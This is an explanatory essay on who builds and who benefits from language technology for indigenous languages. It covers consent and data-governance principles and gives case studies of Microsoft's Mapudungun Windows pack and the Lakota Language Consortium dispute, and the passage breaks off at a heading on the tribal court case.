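# Who builds and who benefits from language technology for indigenous languages

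## What fairness means for tools in indigenous languages

Language technology is software that handles a human language, including keyboards, spell-checkers, dictionaries, translators, speech recognisers and language models. Speakers of English, Spanish or Mandarin have all of these, but speakers of most indigenous languages have few or none, and people from outside the language community have often built the tools that do exist. A language community is the people whose language it is, including those who no longer speak it or are learning it. According to the United Nations (2026), there are more than 476 million indigenous people, about 6.2 per cent of the world's population, and they speak many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Many indigenous languages are losing speakers, partly because governments suppressed them, and communities have responded with revitalisation, which is organised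 work to bring a declining language back into daily use.

Tools can help with that work. But builders need recordings, texts and expert judgement that usually only the community can supply. Builders have obtained these in very different ways, from making formal agreements with tribal bodies to copying whatever was online. This has led to disputes over permission, ownership and spelling.

### How people build the tools

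A developer can either write rules or train a system on a corpus, a collection of texts or recordings.

Spell-checkers show why rules still matter. A spell-checker has to decide whether a string of letters is a word of the language. For English, a long word list is nearly enough, but many indigenous languages build words from long chains of parts. In Ayacucho Quechua, spoken in Peru, *wasiykunapi* is a single word meaning "in my houses": *wasi* (house), *-y* (my), *-kuna* (plural), *-pi* (in). A noun can take one of seven possessive endings or none, the plural ending or none, and about a dozen case forms. That makes nearly 200 forms (8 × 2 × 12 = 192) before counting any other suffixes, so a list covering 5,000 nouns would need close to a million entries. Developers therefore write down the stems and the rules for combining them, and the program accepts any string the rules can produce. This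 work needs very little text, but it does need someone who knows the grammar thoroughly.

Most machine translation systems are now trained on sentence pairs, the same sentence in both languages. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the correct translation becomes a likely output. Good general-purpose systems are trained on millions of pairs. For many indigenous languages, the largest source of pairs is a Bible translation, which has about 31,000 verses if complete. A system trained on scripture will tend to translate a clinic's intake form badly.

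A speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into written text, needs recordings with transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio. A community archive might hold a few dozen hours, most of them without transcripts. Engineers narrow the gap considerably by training first on speech from many languages and then on the small transcribed set, but someone fluent still has to write and check those transcripts.

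The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the machine's transcript divided by the number of words in the correct one. Suppose a speaker says "the old women gather reeds by the river every spring", which is ten words, and the machine outputs "the old woman gather the reeds by river every spring". One word is wrong ("woman"), one is added (the "the" before "reeds") and one is missing (the "the" before "river"), so the error rate is three out of ten, or 30 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors but don't increase the number of words in the correct transcript.

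Word error rates are a poor way to compare speech recognisers across languages. If a Quechua recogniser outputs *wasiykunapa* ("of my houses") instead of *wasiykunapi* ("in my houses"), one letter is wrong and the error rate on that word is 100 per cent. The same mistake in English gets only one word in three wrong. Researchers often give a character error rate as well for this reason. The score also depends on whose transcript counts as correct, which matters more for fairness. If the reference follows one dialect's spelling, a faithful transcript of another dialect is scored as full of errors.

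### Three questions that come apart

Fairness in this field involves three questions, similar to those that political theorists such as Nancy Fraser ask about justice in general. Distribution concerns who gets working tools, and who gets the money and jobs from making them. Procedure concerns who decides, including whether the community agreed, on what terms, and whether it could have refused. Recognition concerns whose way of speaking and writing counts as correct.

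A project can do well on fair distribution and badly on fair procedure. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people speak a language with two dialects, one on the coast and one in the hills, and no agreed spelling. A company downloads 60 hours of broadcasts from the coastal radio station, trains a speech recogniser on them and gives it away. The company has done rather well on distribution, at least for the coast, because people who had no dictation tool now have a free one. It has failed completely on procedure because it used the broadcasts without asking anyone.

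Suppose the company starts again, and this time it obtains written consent from the elected council, pays local transcribers, and hands over the recordings and the model at the end. The procedure looks good. But the council sits on the coast and the transcribers use coastal spellings, so the spell-checker that comes with the recogniser underlines hill spellings, and children in the hill school see their grandparents' words marked as mistakes. That is a failure of recognition, and the signed consent form does not fix it. Or suppose the company negotiates with both groups for two years, settles on two parallel spellings, and runs out of money before it can produce a tool. Both groups had a say and neither's speech is treated as wrong, but they have nothing to use.

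Writers on language technology increasingly hold that recognition depends on what goes into the corpus as well as how the interface looks. In *Plurification in/of language technology*, Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) ask whose language and knowledge the makers of any corpus considered legitimate or normal, and argue that adding more examples from "other cultures" does not answer that question. They also warn that language technology becomes extractive when its makers treat communities only as sources of data.

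### Who has working tools

Distribution is the easiest of the three to measure. In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the amount of text and annotated data available for each. The bottom class, which had almost no data, held 2,191 languages, about 88 per cent, with over a billion speakers. The top class held seven languages. Two years later Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig compared how well systems performed in different languages with how many people spoke them. They found that researchers' attention to a language was more closely linked to its speakers' economic weight than to their number.

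Both measurements predate today's large multilingual models, and the number of languages with some kind of system has grown a lot since. But in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a statement written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project and last revised in June 2026, Pine writes that almost no AI technology can reach English-level quality in any indigenous language. This is the judgement of engineers and language workers "to our knowledge", and they did not run a benchmark. English-level quality is also a very high bar, and a tool well below it can still be useful. The practical worry behind the statement is that vendors demonstrate a product in English to a community that will get something much worse, and the money then goes to the product instead of to teachers.

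Steven Bird, a computational linguist at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, raises a more basic objection to counting coverage. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), he rejects the idea of a single scale of resources that poorly resourced languages must climb. He distinguishes standardised languages, local languages and contact languages, which people use across communities. Someone who speaks a local language at home may already use a contact language at the clinic and the bank, and may not want a banking app in the local language. On this view, a zero in a coverage table sometimes reflects a deprivation and sometimes only how people divide up their languages, and the way to find out which is to ask the speakers.

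### Bird's case against saving languages with technology

Bird had made the larger argument two years earlier, in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). For decades he had promoted digital preservation, mass text collection and recording apps for endangered languages. Then he went to live and work in an Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land, and came to think that this approach risked repeating the causes of language loss. He set out his reasons in the paper.

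The standard rationale for these tools is that linguists record a language, software helps process the recordings, teachers make materials from the results, and the language survives. After 25 years of documentation work, Bird found little evidence that this process had played a significant part in saving any language. Technologists had mostly built prototypes for the early steps and tested them on component scores such as error rates. Nobody was systematically checking whether the tools improved a language's chances of survival.

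Bird also objects to how the work treats people. Speech researchers had written many papers on the "zero resource scenario", in which a program has to find the sounds and words of a language from audio alone. In one case a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, or any contact with speakers. Bird considers the scenario a fiction, since linguists have by now identified and classified every language and there is always at least a word list, and he objects that it shuts out the people who know the language. A similar complaint applies to calling a language "unwritten", because the word treats an oral way of life as if something were missing.

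Languages decline when parents stop passing them to children, often after schools and governments punished their use. A speech recogniser does not address these causes. It may also not serve what people want. In an Australian survey, most people doing language activities cared less about proficiency than about connection, identity and wellbeing. At a government-convened meeting on digital solutions, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, said that "you don't revive a language with an app", and the audience applauded. Bird adds that if a tool only lets people do something they already do in English, they will go back to using English for it.

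The claim about evidence is the strongest part of Bird's argument, though a lack of evaluation does not show that tools fail. Bird does not tell his colleagues to leave. He allows that a dictionary app may be worth having as a mark of digital recognition even if few people look words up in it, since prestige affects whether people keep a language. He advises them to begin with relationships and local aims, return existing archives to communities, support oral learning, and judge projects by how much of the funding reached indigenous participants and what still works after the project ends. He writes as a descendant of settlers and says that he does not speak for his indigenous advisers, but some indigenous speakers have made the same case. Lorna Williams of the Lil'wat First Nation told a UNESCO language technology conference in Paris that the task was to maintain indigenous languages from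 indigenous perspectives.

### Consent and control, and which of the rules are law

Bird bases his argument on self-determination and supports it by quoting the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted. Article 31 gives these peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" what they have inherited, including their knowledge and forms of cultural expression, along with the intellectual property in them. Its examples include oral traditions and literatures but not languages. Article 13 covers languages and writing systems, which it gives peoples the right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on. Recordings of elders' stories therefore clearly fall under Article 31's right of control, while a word list or a set of spelling rules fits more naturally under Article 13.

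The Declaration passed by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that UN declarations are generally not legally binding, but that this one spells out human rights already contained in existing instruments. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur, went further and held that the Declaration reflects commitments in treaties and customary law, a view the United Nations (2016) later cited.

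The practical force of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples depends on the country. Ecuador's constitution makes the rights in the Declaration directly enforceable, according to a United Nations review. In Canada, the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act* (Government of Canada, 2021) obliges the federal government to take all measures necessary to make federal law consistent with the Declaration. Copyright is federal law, so in principle the duty extends to it. British Columbia has a similar provincial law. In November, *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson* (Depner, 2026) reported that the province's new Conservative government had promised to repeal it. By early December the province had asked the Supreme Court of Canada to delay a case that depends on the law, arguing that repeal would make the issues moot,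 according to *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring* (Powless, 2026).

Free, prior and informed consent is a people's agreement, given without pressure, before the work starts and with knowledge of what it involves. The Declaration applies it to relocation, laws and administrative measures, projects on indigenous land, and cultural and intellectual property, for which states must provide redress if someone took it without consent. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, also cites a treaty committee's call for states to obtain consent when the preservation of a people's cultural resources is at risk. These duties fall on states, and no article of the Declaration deals with a company that trains a translation system. People who ask software firms to obtain this consent are therefore extending the principle, which is reasonable because firms now collect much of the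 language data.

The extension raises two difficulties. The first is that people cannot foresee every later use of what they agree to. An elder who agreed in 1995 to a recording for a school dictionary could not have foreseen a synthetic copy of her voice. Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, writing in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle*, want consent at every stage from design to revision, and add that some knowledge should never become digital. Pine and the two organisations likewise ask for consent that continues up to and beyond release. The second difficulty is deciding who can give consent. States are supposed to deal with a people's own representative institutions, but a language seldom has its own government, and its speakers may live under dozens of councils, in several countries, or in cities far from any of those councils. Bird's warning that no community speaks with a single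 voice applies here, since an outsider who finds someone willing to sign may have taken one side in a local dispute.

The OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) address a narrower version of the fairness question for First Nations in Canada. A committee running a health survey coined the term in 1998, at first as "OCA". Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers the data at every stage, from collection to destruction. Access means that the community can get data about itself wherever they are held, and can decide who else may. Possession means physical custody, which the committee added because data on somebody else's server are hard to control.

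The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014) recounts the history behind these principles. Between 1982 and 1985, a university researcher took 883 vials of blood from Nuu-chah-nulth people for a study of arthritis, then carried the samples to Utah and Oxford and published over 200 reports from them, some on migration theories that contradicted the people's own account of their origins. The case is closely parallel to recordings of speech that people gave for one purpose and researchers took away and used for others.

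OCAP is a trademarked set of principles, not a statute. It gains legal force when a First Nation writes it into its own privacy law or a data-sharing agreement. Canada's research funders mention it in the ethics rules that universities must follow to receive grants, but in 2014 the Centre complained that these rules made OCAP one consideration among several and had researchers check it against their own institution's policies. OCAP is specific to First Nations and does not cover Inuit, Métis or anyone outside Canada.

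The CARE principles are not law either, but they have the wider reach. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, issued them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, trace the principles partly to OCAP and to Inuit research protocols. The principles summarize the broader claim of indigenous data sovereignty, that a people has the right to govern data about itself, its land and its culture, wherever the data are held.

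The Alliance wrote CARE with the FAIR principles in mind. Mark Wilkinson and colleagues had published these in 2016, proposing that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive with 40 hours of elders' stories meets FAIR if each file has a permanent identifier, a catalogue entry, a standard format and a clear licence. It can meet all these conditions even if someone made the recordings without permission and no descendant of the speakers can use them. CARE addresses what the holders of the files owe to people. The two sets of principles are compatible in theory, since "accessible" in FAIR allows for passwords and conditions, but advocates of open data tend to read "reusable" as "reusable by anyone", which leads to disputes. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised mining of its data and once demanded that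 AI repositories delete material extracted from it.

### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright is binding law almost everywhere, but it gives indigenous communities limited help. It protects particular works and recordings, such as one written version of a story or one tape, and it belongs to an identifiable author or maker. When an elder is recorded, the legal maker is often the visiting linguist or a university. Copyright also expires. Most countries protect a written work for at least fifty years after the author's death, and the United States and the European Union for seventy, after which anyone may use it. Many of the texts that matter most to a revitalisation programme are missionary grammars and early collections of stories whose protection ran out long ago. A story older than any known author may never have been protected.

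Copyright also does not cover a language. It can protect a dictionary's definitions and example sentences, but not the words themselves, their endings or the rules for joining them. Training extracts mostly these unprotected elements from a corpus. A company could therefore clear every copyright in its corpus without speaking to the people whose language it is. For this reason, Pine and the two organisations tell communities to ask technology companies how they obtain consent from copyright holders and, separately, from indigenous communities.

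The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* attributes the gap to the lack of any law or concept in Western society that recognises a community's rights in its information. That is a little sweeping, since geographical indications, for instance, let a region's producers share rights in a name, but it is close to the truth for recordings and texts. This lack of recognition can lead to conflict within communities as well as with outsiders, because a person may hold a copyright that the tribe believes belongs to everyone. That question is central to the dispute over the Lakota recordings.

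Contracts can give owners of language data some protection beyond copyright. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, wrote its own Kaitiakitanga licence for its language data. But a licence binds only people who agree to it. If someone copies the files without agreeing, the owner has to rely on copyright and pay for a lawsuit.

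## Microsoft Windows in Mapudungun, 2005 to 2006

The Mapuche live in southern Chile and in Argentina. The two states conquered their territory in the nineteenth century, and schools and the church then pushed their language out of public life. Estimates of the number of remaining speakers in Chile range from about 100,000 to 400,000, and most Mapuche do not speak the language. Its name is spelled Mapudungun or Mapuzugun depending on the alphabet, and the choice of alphabet became a large part of the dispute over Windows.

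In November 2003 Microsoft signed a technology agreement with the Chilean government, which led to a Mapudungun version of Windows XP. Three public bodies helped: the education ministry, the Universidad de La Frontera in Temuco, and CONADI, the state agency for indigenous development. Azkintuwe (2005), a Mapuche newspaper, reported that Microsoft had been working on the project since December 2004 and that linguists, Mapuche speakers and transcribers at the university were translating 150,000 terms. The result was a Language Interface Pack, an add-on that translates the menus and messages of an existing copy of Windows, in this case a Spanish one.

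Mapuche speakers therefore worked on the translation. The complaint was about who had decided that it should happen, and how.

### The letter and the lawsuit

On 12 August 2005 a group of traditional Mapuche authorities met on Cerro Ñielol, a historic site in Temuco, and wrote to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. mapuche.nl's *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates* (2005) gives the English text. The signatories accepted that the agreement was well meant, but wrote that the Mapuche had already lost their land, forests and rivers, and that their language and beliefs were their last resources. They objected that CONADI, the ministry and the university, which they called non-Mapuche bodies, had given themselves the right to manage the language. They expected the software to benefit mainly people who could already use computers. Because the United Nations did not adopt its declaration on indigenous rights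 until 2007, the signatories relied on a 1995 report by a UN special rapporteur, who had called for the free and informed consent of traditional owners before anyone recorded, studied or used their heritage. They urged Gates to revise the agreement and offered to talk.

OhmyNews, a citizen-journalism site, reported that Gates did not reply. Microsoft presented the final version more than fourteen months later, on 30 October 2006, according to *El romance entre tecnología y lenguas originarias* (Zapata, 2006). At the launch in the southern town of Los Sauces, the company said it wanted to help the Mapuche embrace the digital age. In *Mapudungun is not a map to a dungeon*, Kaplan (2006), a Microsoft employee, wrote that the language had no official status or protection, and that the Chilean government's support for the software could count as "a first substantial step". A few weeks later, a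 reader replied "No good deed goes unpunished" and linked to news of the lawsuit.

The leaders had brought a protection action, a fast procedure that lets a Chilean appeals court stop an arbitrary or illegal act that infringes certain constitutional rights. Reports of what happened next conflict. OhmyNews reported that the Temuco appeals court declared the action admissible on 23 November, which meant only that the judges would examine it. On the same day, Long (2006) wrote in the Reuters report *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* that a Temuco judge had sent the case to Santiago, where another judge would decide within two weeks whether Microsoft had a case to answer. On 8 December, Swerlick (2006), in *Lost in Translation*, still expected a hearing in Santiago. There seems to be no public record of a ruling, and Doyle (2009) did not mention one when she criticised the agreement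 in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*.

The action had a weak legal basis in any case. In a report by the news agency ADITAL, which Azkintuwe carried in 2005, Patricio Mamani, a lawyer specialising in indigenous law, explained that indigenous peoples could not use protection actions to defend their traditional knowledge, because the Chilean constitution did not recognise these peoples. Until 2008, Chile had also not ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which obliges states to consult indigenous peoples on measures that affect them. A book by the same appeals court, the Corte de Apelaciones de Temuco, presents its ruling in a 2012 protection case under the heading of consultation as a substantive duty of the state. The leaders may have sued a few years too early, although the duty to consult would have bound the ministry and CONADI, not Microsoft.

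### Mapuche arguments for and against

José Calfuqueo, who headed CONADI's culture and education department, argued that the software would help to revitalise the language throughout Chile and bring it into global digital culture. Eliseo Cañulef, a linguist at the Universidad de La Frontera who prepared material for the translation, called such projects useful and valid tools for the Mapuche and said they needed to start engaging with new technology. Both men worked for institutions that ran the project, and the press reports quote no independent user who supported it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people installed the pack, so the claim that it would help the language remains untested.

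Elisa Loncon, a Mapuche linguist who in 2021 became the first president of Chile's Constitutional Convention, made the fullest case against the project. Writing in Azkintuwe, she agreed that putting Mapudungun on computers could greatly raise its standing. But she thought the government should have spent its money on teachers, teaching programmes and Mapudungun software for civil society. She also pointed out that nobody outside the university team knew what linguistic criteria it was using, at a time when the language's grammar still lacked up-to-date formal study.

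Loncon's other main objection was to the licence, under which the Mapuche would need Microsoft's permission to use a product in their own language and could not correct or adapt it. Doyle later went further and argued that the agreement privatised the production of digital content in Mapudungun. This is an exaggeration, since anyone could still write the language in any program, and Zapata expected the pack to be a free download, as the Quechua one was. Loncon's point about corrections is stronger. If a Mapuche teacher disliked the chosen word for "file", or the alphabet, only Microsoft could change it. With open-source software she could have made her own version.

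Loncon also feared that the software's owner could leave hidden ways into Mapuche computers for the security services. She offered no evidence for this, but a joint project of the state and a foreign company was bound to meet suspicion. The same issue of the newspaper carried a long report on a police intelligence file, which the government had admitted was genuine, about Mapuche-Huilliche communities on the island of Chiloé.

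### Three alphabets

Jesuit missionaries began writing Mapudungun down around 1600, and by the mid-1980s more than thirty unofficial alphabets were in circulation. Three alphabets matter now. Linguists promoted Unificado in the 1980s and kept it fairly close to Spanish. In the same decade Anselmo Raguileo, working within the Mapuche movement, designed Ragileo with letters deliberately unlike those of Spanish. Microsoft used the third, Azümchefe, which is CONADI's alphabet. CONADI's council adopted it in 2003 after what Azkintuwe described as four years of research coordinated with indigenous organisations.

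Most letters are the same in all three. The main differences, following the comparison in Ahumada, Gutierrez and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Educational Tools for Mapuzugun*, are these:

| Approximate sound | Unificado | Ragileo | Azümchefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *th* in "thin" | d | z | z |
| *ng* in "sing" | ng | g | g |
| soft *g* in Spanish *agua* | g | q | q |
| *tr* in "train" | tr | x | tx |
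| *ch* in "church" | ch | c | ch |
| *lli* in "million" | ll | j | ll |
| high vowel, lips unrounded | ü | v | ü |
| *l* with the tongue on the teeth | underlined l | b | lh |
| *n* with the tongue on the teeth | underlined n | h | nh |
| *t* with the tongue on the teeth | underlined t | t | t' |

The word for "butterfly" is *llampüdken* in Unificado, *jampvzken* in Ragileo and *llampüzken* in Azümchefe. The language's name also changes, from *Mapudungun* in Unificado to *Mapuzugun* in the other two alphabets, where *z* replaces *d* and *g* replaces *ng*.

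A program can easily make mistakes when converting *ng* to *g*, because Unificado also has a plain *g*, which has to become *q*. If the program changes every *g* to *q* first, it outputs *Mapuzunqun*. If it changes *ng* to *g* first and then every *g* to *q*, it outputs *Mapuzuqun*. Ahumada and colleagues avoid both errors by storing each converted *ng* in a temporary variable, changing the remaining *g*s to *q*, and then restoring the saved *g*.

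Critics of Azümchefe made two complaints. One was that it misrepresents the sounds of the language. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco who had taught Mapudungun for decades, held this view and called CONADI's decision hasty, and Loncon agreed with him about the sounds. Aucán Huilcamán, the best-known leader of the protest, preferred Ragileo as closer to the original language and free of political interests. (Academics had rejected Ragileo as ideological.)

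The linguistic evidence is mixed. Zúñiga (2001), in *Escribir en mapudungun*, compared the older alphabets and gave an example of an ambiguous spelling in Unificado. There, *elullafiñ* can mean either "I did not give it to him for his benefit", with two separate *l* sounds, or "I will give it to him and see what happens", with the single sound that Unificado writes *ll*. Ragileo avoids the ambiguity by spelling the second one *elujafiñ*. Azümchefe kept *ll* for that sound and so should have the same problem, but it has a letter for the *t* made against the teeth, which Ragileo lacks. Zúñiga also noted that most people who wrote in Ragileo left out its *b* and *h*, and that its use of *v* as a vowel makes the alphabet harder for readers of Spanish to learn.

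The other complaint, that the state had imposed the alphabet, is more convincing. Loncon wrote that an official decree could not replace a free process among the speakers. She objected to how the alphabet was chosen, and wanting a single alphabet was common in the Mapuche movement. An analysis in the same issue of Azkintuwe, arguing for regional autonomy, described settling on one way of writing as the main task in adapting the language to modern needs. Zúñiga thought the decision belonged to native speakers who want to write, and he quoted the Mapuche poet Leonel Lienlaf, who expected the most practical alphabet to gain legitimacy through use. A default setting in Windows interferes with that process, because people use what comes with the computer.

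The dispute over alphabets has continued. Loncon published a 2017 article, *Mapuzugun mapuce rakizuwam mew*, in the Ragileo alphabet, and in the Spanish version she regretted the lack of agreement and argued for unification. Her latest article in the language, Loncon (2026), in *Mapuzugun wirikan*, uses spellings such as *itxofill* and *nüqkülen*, which match Azümchefe, the alphabet she had criticised in 2005. It isn't clear whether she changed her mind or the journal chose the spelling.

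### Whether a people can own its language

Long presented the lawsuit as a test of whether anyone can own the language they speak, and reported that many Chileans online thought the idea absurd. The idea of owning a language was not new. The blog of PARADISEC, an Australian archive of endangered-language recordings, quoted guidance from an Aboriginal language collection, according to which many speakers regard their language as intellectual property handed down by their ancestors and want people to consult them before any public use. The same post quoted the linguist Mark Liberman, who suspected that if property law accepted this idea, the consequences would "surprise and displease" many of the idea's supporters.

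Liberman seems right about ordinary property, which an owner can sell, charge for, and stop others from using. Kaplan's post traces the English word "gaucho" to Mapudungun by way of Spanish, and under full ownership anyone using the word would need a licence from its owner. The worse effects would fall on the Mapuche themselves. Some body would have to hold the title to the language, and a poet who ignored that body's preferred alphabet would be infringing its rights. That is close to what Loncon feared from Microsoft. The leaders did not want a right they could sell. The UN passage they quoted to Gates describes custody of heritage as "collective, permanent and inalienable", which is closer to guardianship than to ownership.

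A right to be consulted does not depend on any such theory. A government that plans to turn a public road into a motorway owes the residents a hearing, even though they do not own the road. The Chilean state had chosen a spelling for another people's language and then lent its authority to a company that spread it, which is reason enough to ask the people concerned. A contributor to PARADISEC's *When language met law* (2006) guessed that the case was more about recognition and consultation than money or ownership. Huilcamán complained to Reuters that Microsoft and the ministry had acted without "the slightest consultation". The blogger Ahni, who reposted the Reuters story, argued that good intentions and even real benefits do not excuse deciding for a nation without talking to it.

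Huilcamán sometimes asked for more than this. He told one interviewer that the speakers should decide whether their language appeared on the web at all. Such a veto would have applied to every Mapuche who wanted the language online.

A veto would also have required somebody entitled to use it, and the Mapuche had no single government. Seven people from five places signed the letter to Gates. The first listed was José Luis Huilcamán, a community head and the father of Aucán Huilcamán, who was then trying to collect 40,000 signatures to stand for president of Chile. News agencies rang Aucán about Microsoft while he was giving an interview about the campaign. He may well have been sincere, but he also had a use for the publicity. CONADI had a rival claim because indigenous representatives sat on it, though the signatories regarded it as an arm of the state. On Chiloé, most communities belonged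 to a council of caciques, and some to a separate federation with links to the governing parties. By Aucán Huilcamán's own estimate, 40 per cent of Mapuche lived in Santiago, far from the communities whose heads had signed.

Having several Mapuche leaderships is a serious problem for free, prior and informed consent, which requires someone who can say yes or no for everyone. It is a much smaller problem for consultation, since a ministry can listen to several leaderships without ranking them. Osborn (2006), a specialist in adapting software to African languages, was puzzled in *MS & Mapuche conflict re localized Windows* that Microsoft had got so far without encountering the views of the traditional authorities, and wondered whether it had relied on university linguists with few ties to the communities. Talks would probably have brought out some demands that Microsoft could meet. The menus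 were a fixed list of phrases and the rules for converting between alphabets fit on a page, so offering all three alphabets would have taken little work beyond some checking by hand.

### A tool that accepts all three

The program that Ahumada and colleagues released in 2022 does not require users to choose an alphabet. A Mapuche instructor of Mapuzugun led the work, a university programme for indigenous students paid for part of it, and the interface is in Mapuzugun and Spanish. Earlier tools mostly used one spelling system. A normaliser from 2012 could output only one alphabet, and an OpenOffice spell-checker from a project between the Universidad de La Frontera and Carnegie Mellon University had the same limitation.

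The program first identifies which alphabet a text uses by converting the text and then converting it back. Suppose someone types *llampüdken* and the program guesses Ragileo. Converting from Ragileo to Azümchefe changes nothing, since the word contains none of the letters special to Ragileo. Converting back changes *ll* to *j* and *ü* to *v*, which gives *jampvdken*. The guess was wrong because this differs from the input. A word like *amuy* ("went") stays the same in every conversion because all three alphabets spell it alike.

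The program then rewrites the word in the Ragileo alphabet, which has the simplest match between letters and sounds, and splits it into its parts. It breaks *txekayawkelai* into *txeka* (walk), *yaw* (go about), *ke* (habitually), *la* (not) and *i* (he or she), with a plain Spanish gloss for each. The learner has to combine the glosses to get "he or she does not usually go for walks".

Ahumada and colleagues tested this with 32 volunteers, from beginners to people who had spoken the language since early childhood. The volunteers translated three words and one phrase into Spanish, first without the tool and then with it, and an instructor marked each answer from 0 to 3. The average score rose from 1.94 to 2.44 on one word, from 1.81 to 2.05 on another, and from 2.42 to 2.72 on the phrase. On the third word, which many learners already knew, it fell from 2.33 to 2.14, perhaps because seeing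 the word in pieces confused them. The gains are modest and may come partly from having a second try at each item. The fluent speakers preferred not to use the tool, so the averages with the tool leave them out. The study did not test the alphabet converter separately.

Recruitment was harder than the programming. In a preliminary round, the team contacted more than 200 people who had studied the language and received nine completed answers. The team attributed the low response partly to strong distrust of universities, which had long used indigenous speakers only as sources of information. Teaching has also developed outside the universities. Global Voices' *The Mapuche Language Finding New Trails Online* (2017) describes Kimeltuwe, a project that teaches through Facebook and has reached Mapuche people who had not previously wanted to learn the language.

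## The Lakota recordings and the dispute over who owns them

The Mapuche leaders complained that nobody had consulted them. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit, did ask the elders it recorded from the Standing Rock reservation, and they signed a form in return for payment. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe is suing the consortium anyway. The two sides disagree about how much one speaker's signature can settle when many people share the language and the stories.

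Standing Rock straddles the border between North and South Dakota. Its people's ancestral languages are Lakota and Dakota, whose speakers can understand each other. Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, put the number of speakers at around 2,000, most of them elders, so a good recording of a fluent speaker is hard to replace.

Jan Ullrich, a Czech linguist, and Wilhelm Meya, an Austrian anthropologist, founded the consortium in the early 2000s. Schafer (2024), reporting on the dispute for the indigenous news organisation ICT, writes that Ullrich began working in 2005 with Delores Taken Alive, a Standing Rock elder born in 1933. He used recordings of her and other elders to compile a dictionary, and the consortium later produced a dictionary app, a phone keyboard, a grammar, flashcards and children's books. By 2016 it was also developing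 a standardised school curriculum, and one of its organisers told the local broadcaster SDPB that it wanted learners to find Lakota as easily as Spanish or French (*Lakota Summer Institute Set For Three Weeks in June*, 2016). At first the tribe welcomed the work as a way to help revive the language.

*Speaking Authorship*, a student article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, recounts that the consortium registered the copyrights in its name alone. Tribal members therefore need its permission to use the materials, and may have to pay, even for a recording of a relative. For the recordings themselves, the consortium relies on releases that the speakers signed. One from July 2007 gives it "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" recordings of the speaker in any present or future format, in whole, in part or "distorted in form". The elders earned up to 50 dollars an hour.

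### Ray Taken Alive and the ban of 2022

Delores Taken Alive died in 2020. Her grandson Ray, who teaches Lakota at a high school on the reservation, asked for every recording of her that he could find, in case she had left him a message he had missed. The tribal radio station gave him its copies. Ray says Ullrich told him that the consortium could not share its recordings without a grant. The consortium may have needed the money to find and copy the files, but it did not answer Schafer's questions.

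In January 2021 Taken Alive used lesson 49 of the consortium's grammar book to make a lesson on Memrise, a language-learning app. People had assured him that the consortium would be happy to see its materials used. Instead it sent Memrise a copyright notice, and Memrise deleted the lesson. He told the story that month in an essay, the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*. He later told Schafer that the notice amounted to telling a Lakota person that they can't speak their language.

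The notice left him free to teach the same words in his own way, because copyright covers how a grammar book explains and arranges its material. But his grandmother was a primary source for that book. Even if nobody owns the words, her family has a real grievance, because they could not base a lesson on the book without asking the publisher.

He also objected to how the consortium shared the money. From its tax filings he calculated that it took in 1,346,447 dollars, before expenses, from sales, classes and services between 2014 and 2018. In 2018 Meya received about 115,000 dollars and Ullrich about 100,000, while income per person in Taken Alive's county was 16,449 dollars. The hourly rate for elders was not especially low, since Meya's pay comes to about 55 dollars an hour over a full-time year of 2,080 hours. But elders were paid only for the hours they spent recording and got no share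 of later sales, while the consortium could sell the results for decades.

On 3 May 2022 the tribal council banned the consortium, its sister organisation The Language Conservancy, Meya and Ullrich from the reservation. According to a local report, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banishes Lakota Language Consortium*, the vote was unanimous and the council accused them of misappropriating the language and culture. The City's *Nonprofit Receives Grant to Teach Lakota Language in NYC* (2022) mentions a further complaint that their teaching lacked cultural sensitivity. The resolution also demanded fair pay for speakers in any future project with outsiders. The radio programme Native America Calling presented the affair as a cautionary tale for tribes that bring in outside help with their languages.

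According to Schafer, the ban was partly a response to the consortium's treatment of Taken Alive, whom it had attacked in a press release in May 2021, a year before the vote. In March 2023, after the ban, Meya, Ullrich and Alex Fire Thunder, an Oglala Lakota who was then the consortium's executive director, complained to a South Dakota education ethics board that Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, were running a malicious campaign of defamation. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, and in June the board let them keep their teaching licences.

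Some Lakota people and schools work with the consortium, though, so the dispute is not simply between the Lakota and two Europeans. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, whose Pine Ridge reservation is in south-western South Dakota, was the only one of the state's nine tribes that did not write a letter. It had supported the consortium before, and three schools at Pine Ridge work with the consortium. Most of the consortium's board members are Native. Its chair, Tipiziwin Tolman, is an enrolled member of the Standing Rock tribe, according to an October 2025 press release about her appointment to a UNESCO task force.

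### The case in tribal court

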